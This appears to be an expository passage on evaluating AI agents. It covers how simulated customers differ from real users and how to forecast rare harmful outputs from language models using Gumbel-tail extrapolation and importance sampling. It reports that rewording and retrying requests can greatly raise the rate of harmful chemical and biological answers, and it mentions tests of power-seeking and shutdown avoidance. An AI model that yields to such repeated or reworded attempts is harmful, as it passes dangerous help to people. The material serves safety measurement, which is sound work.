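Much of the research on simulated users relies on τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. In each task, the model that plays the customer receives a private instruction with a goal and constraints. It writes the customer's messages one at a time, while the agent replies, follows company policy and changes records in a database. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct result. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) points out that the simulated customer ends the conversation only once it has reached its goal, so it can never lose interest.

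The choice of simulator can change the result. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, tested the same agent, GPT-5.5, with seven simulated users on 375 tasks of this kind, and its average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator. In 24.4% of the successful runs, the simulated user had broken its own instructions. One claimed to be switching off airplane mode on its phone but never did. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. This barely affected the success rate, but in successful runs it saved the agent about one tool call on average, so the agent passed an easier test than the one intended. Jain and Sandhu measure only whether simulated users follow instructions, and a simulator could follow them perfectly and still behave unlike a person.

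### Simulated and real users on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent failed in 36.4% of conversations with people and in as few as 22.2% with simulated users, so simulation underestimated the failure rate by a factor of up to 1.6. The factor is small partly because the failures are so common. If an agent fails only with unusual customers, simulation could underestimate its failure rate by much more.

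GPT-4o, a model from 2024, differed from people in these ways:

| Share of user messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite phrases | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users were also less accusatory than real people. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to make it more like the people they had observed, and tested it on only 50 tasks. Some features improved, but the simulator's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

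Simulators trained on real conversations also have this problem. Certainty was expressed in 10.6% of messages from one such simulator, UserLM-8B, compared with 1.0% of people's messages. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) finds that a third of people's messages only repeat what they have already written. A newer model, UserLM-2.0, came closest to the pace at which people reveal information. It had covered 90% of its task by the end of a conversation, compared with 68% for UserLM-8B.

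Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, grouped 18 retail tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs, then gave the same tasks to people in four countries. With American participants, the success rate for a group of tasks differed from the simulated rate by 15.1 percentage points on average. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the agent succeeded with 39.0% of these participants. On tasks where it had failed in all five runs, it succeeded with 30.8%. Selection explains part of this second gap, since a task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of five failures in a row. The average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

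Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. People misunderstood what the task required or did only part of it. Some of these failures may come from the experiment, because participants had to pursue a goal someone else had written, while real customers know what they want.

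### Uncommon behavior

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated users across the whole range of behavior. In the study, 24 simulators pursued the same goals as the users in 5,000 real coding conversations and 5,000 real writing conversations. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. For coding, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, was 0.028 between two sets of real users and 0.246 between real users and the best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini produced too few terse, commanding users and too many friendly ones who greeted and thanked the assistant.

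With 500 groups, each averages about ten real conversations, so a behavior that occurs once in 5,000 conversations cannot form a group of its own.

Chen studied 2,790 conversations between an automated sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in 374 of the conversations, Chen gave a language model the real conversation so far and had it write the customer's next message. Another model call classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The share in which the customer seemed to be considering a purchase was 21.9% for the real messages and 40.1% for the simulated ones.

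Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy), its messages then scored 0.10 too high for eventual non-buyers and 0.19 too low for eventual buyers. Chen concludes that prompting cannot solve the problem, because the simulator still cannot identify who will walk away. But even a perfect simulator would show this pattern. It has only the conversation so far to go on, which does not determine who will buy, so its messages have to be a mixture of what both groups would write. Weighted by the shares of buyers and non-buyers in the full dataset, the two errors nearly cancel, leaving 0.02, compared with 0.31 for the original prompt. The study is therefore good evidence that simulated customers are too willing to buy by default, but not that prompting cannot fix this.

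Users also react to the agent, which matters when developers test a new one. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with either a helpful agent or a deliberately bad one. Reported frustration rose from 0.06 with the helpful agent to 0.16 with the bad one, and confusion rose from 0.06 to 0.10. Simulators that drew on real conversations adapted more realistically to unfamiliar agent behavior than a simulator given only a prompt, but all of them differed noticeably from people.

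Some developers build simulated users that are deliberately difficult. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) simulates customers who lose patience after repeated failures or ask for things the system cannot do. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator on 13 behaviors found in real conversations, such as gradually shifting goals and refusing to answer clarifying questions. Such simulators test agents on a wider range of behaviors, but estimating a failure rate still requires knowing how often each behavior occurs in real use. If an agent mishandles 5% of customers who contradict themselves, and no other customers, its failure rate is 1 in 2,000 when 1% of customers contradict themselves and 1 in 200,000 when 0.01% do.

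These comparisons cannot measure that frequency for very rare behavior. Even a sample of 5,000 real conversations has only a 5% chance of including a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

### Elicitation probability and the Gumbel tail

Developers can extrapolate from test queries much as traffic engineers do from near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) begins with the elicitation probability p, the probability that a given query produces a particular kind of bad output. A language model's words are normally sampled from a distribution, so the same query can get a harmless answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. A tester can estimate p by sending the query many times. If the bad output is one specific text, the tester can instead compute p exactly by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to the text's successive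 words.

The method converts p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. A p of 10⁻⁶ has a score of −2.6, a p of 0.01 has −1.5, and a p of 0.5 has 0.37. The score has no upper limit as p approaches 1, so extrapolating it can never give a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The forecast rests on log S being nearly a straight line for high scores, for the following reason:

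1. Jones and colleagues assume the case ξ = 0 of extreme value theory, called the Gumbel distribution, in which the largest score stays below x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)).
2. The probability of exceeding x is therefore 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(x − μ)/β).
3. For large x, ε is small, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε.
4. The logarithm of this probability is then about −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x.

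The individual scores do not have to follow a Gumbel distribution, as long as their tail has this exponential form.

The tester fits a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares and extends it to higher scores. Here ψ is the score and S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The highest score in a deployment of n queries should be near the level that one query in n exceeds, so the tester forecasts it by setting S = 1/n and solving for ψ.

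Suppose a developer measures p for 1,000 test queries. Four of the ten highest values are:

| Rank | p | Score ψ | S | log S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | −2.22 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | −2.36 | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| 5 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | −2.54 | 0.005 | −5.30 |
| 10 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | −2.68 | 0.010 | −4.61 |

If all ten lie on the same line, that line is log S = −5ψ − 18.0. For 100,000 queries, log S is −11.5, so ψ = −1.30 and p = exp(−exp(1.30)), or about 2.5%. The worst of 100,000 queries would thus have about a 1-in-40 chance of producing a bad output, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the worst of the 1,000 test queries.

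The same line also forecasts the total risk. Adding up the forecast probabilities for all 100,000 queries gives 0.14 expected bad outputs if the model answers each query once. Multiplying the total risk of the 1,000 test queries by 100 gives only 0.015, because most of the risk comes from queries too rare to appear in the test.

The slope is estimated from only ten values, so its relative standard error is at least about a third. If we hold the tenth value fixed and make the spread of the top scores a third narrower or wider, the forecast for the worst query ranges from 0.3% to 10%. Fixing ξ at zero leaves out another source of uncertainty, since the collision rate in the time-to-collision (TTC) example depended heavily on ξ. Jones and colleagues justify this choice by analogy with how regularly a model's prediction errors shrink during training, which makes it plausible but does not prove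 it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues measured whether Claude models from 2024 would give harmful information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each subject. In most tests, p was the probability that the model would give one specific harmful answer to a query. The group used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecast with the actual highest value.

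The baseline fits a log-normal distribution to −log p, which is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the log-normal. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated in 34% of cases and the log-normal in 72%. As with drivers' accelerations, a curve fitted to ordinary cases tended to underestimate how often extremes occur.

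When extrapolating from 900 to 90,000 queries, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. Many of these errors probably involve probabilities too small to matter much, since the average absolute error in p was below 0.02.

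The log-normal did far worse at forecasting how many queries have a p above a chosen level, such as 0.5. Its average error was 3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten, compared with about 0.8 for the Gumbel-tail method. As with the braking quantiles, a moderate error in the worst score becomes a huge error in the frequency of bad queries.

A specific answer is only a stand-in for harmful help in general, so in a smaller check the group sampled each query 100 to 500 times and looked for useful information anywhere in the answer. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 0.5. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the error was 0.06 powers of ten, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal. But choosing an option on a test may not reflect what an agent would do with real tools.

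### Measuring small probabilities cheaply

Repeated sampling is expensive when p is small. At p = 10⁻⁴, there is a 95% chance that 500 samples contain no bad output at all. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They shift the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that refuses less often, draw k outputs x from that version, and calculate

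p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(x) · P_original(x) / P_unsafe(x),

where h(x) is 1 if another model judges the output harmful and 0 if not. To keep the probability ratios from varying too widely, the method can mix the two models' word probabilities, or use the unsafe version only for the start of an answer and let the original finish it.

This technique needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy, so 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. When it is used for traffic, every error in the behavior model carries over to the estimate. Here the probabilities in the formula are the agent's own, and a developer can compute them exactly, so the estimate of p for a given query is unbiased apart from mistakes by the judge.

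Angell and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and complied at least once with 74.0% when it answered each one 10,000 times. Rewording a request could also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one request, that probability rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording to 0.19 with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

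They also forecast the risk of unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with p at or below a level τ, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They measured F on 30% of 7,725 reworded queries and used it to predict the worst cases in the other 70%. The predictions were reliable at different levels of τ, but the test was easy because the random split put rewordings of almost every request in both parts, and the second part was only 2.3 times the size of the first. The method also uses the observed shares instead of fitting a tail, so it assigns zero probability to any p above the highest one measured. The result supports the estimates of p but provides little evidence about extrapolating to far larger deployments.

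### What is easier than in traffic, and what is not

Nobody can replay a near miss on the road a thousand times to see how often it ends in a collision. A TTC of 1 second measures how close the cars came, but not how likely they were to collide. For a single query to a language model, p is the probability of failure itself, so there is no need to assume that failures and near misses have the same causes. Forecasts are also easier to check, because Jones and colleagues could generate 90,000 queries and compare the results with the forecast, whereas the European test drivers had no collisions to compare with one.

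Extrapolating from one set of queries to another also relies on the assumption about causes. Suppose one query in 50,000 belongs to a type that always fails and has no milder versions. A test with 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none, in which case its ten highest scores would not reveal the problem, yet a deployment with 100,000 queries would have about two such failures. The tests also went only as far as 90,000 queries, or 500,000 for total risk, while widely used models receive billions.

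Both forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. People who want a harmful answer break this assumption by trying again. In the worked example, the total of 0.14 assumes that the model answers each query once, but someone who sent the worst query 100 times would have a 92% chance of getting a bad output. Rewording the request can also help them. On a subset of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful output within 100 attempts for 11% of the original requests, but for 61% when they used the most harmful rewording of each. Jones and colleagues did not study adaptive users or other changes in the distribution.

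Estimating failure rates on long tasks again requires a behavior model. When an agent exchanges 20 messages with a customer, the probability of failure depends on how the customer responds to each reply. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations with a simulated user. The estimate would then be unbiased only for that simulated user, and it could be far too low if real customers are more hostile or confused. Even a simulated user who gives information too early shortens the task and removes steps at which the agent might have failed.

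A developer could avoid some of this by applying Chen's procedure to the agent. They would stop recorded conversations with real users at various points, sample the agent's next action many times and measure how often it is harmful. The user messages up to each point would then come from real people, including their confusion and anger. But those people were responding to an earlier version of the agent, and the measurement would miss failures that take several more exchanges to develop.
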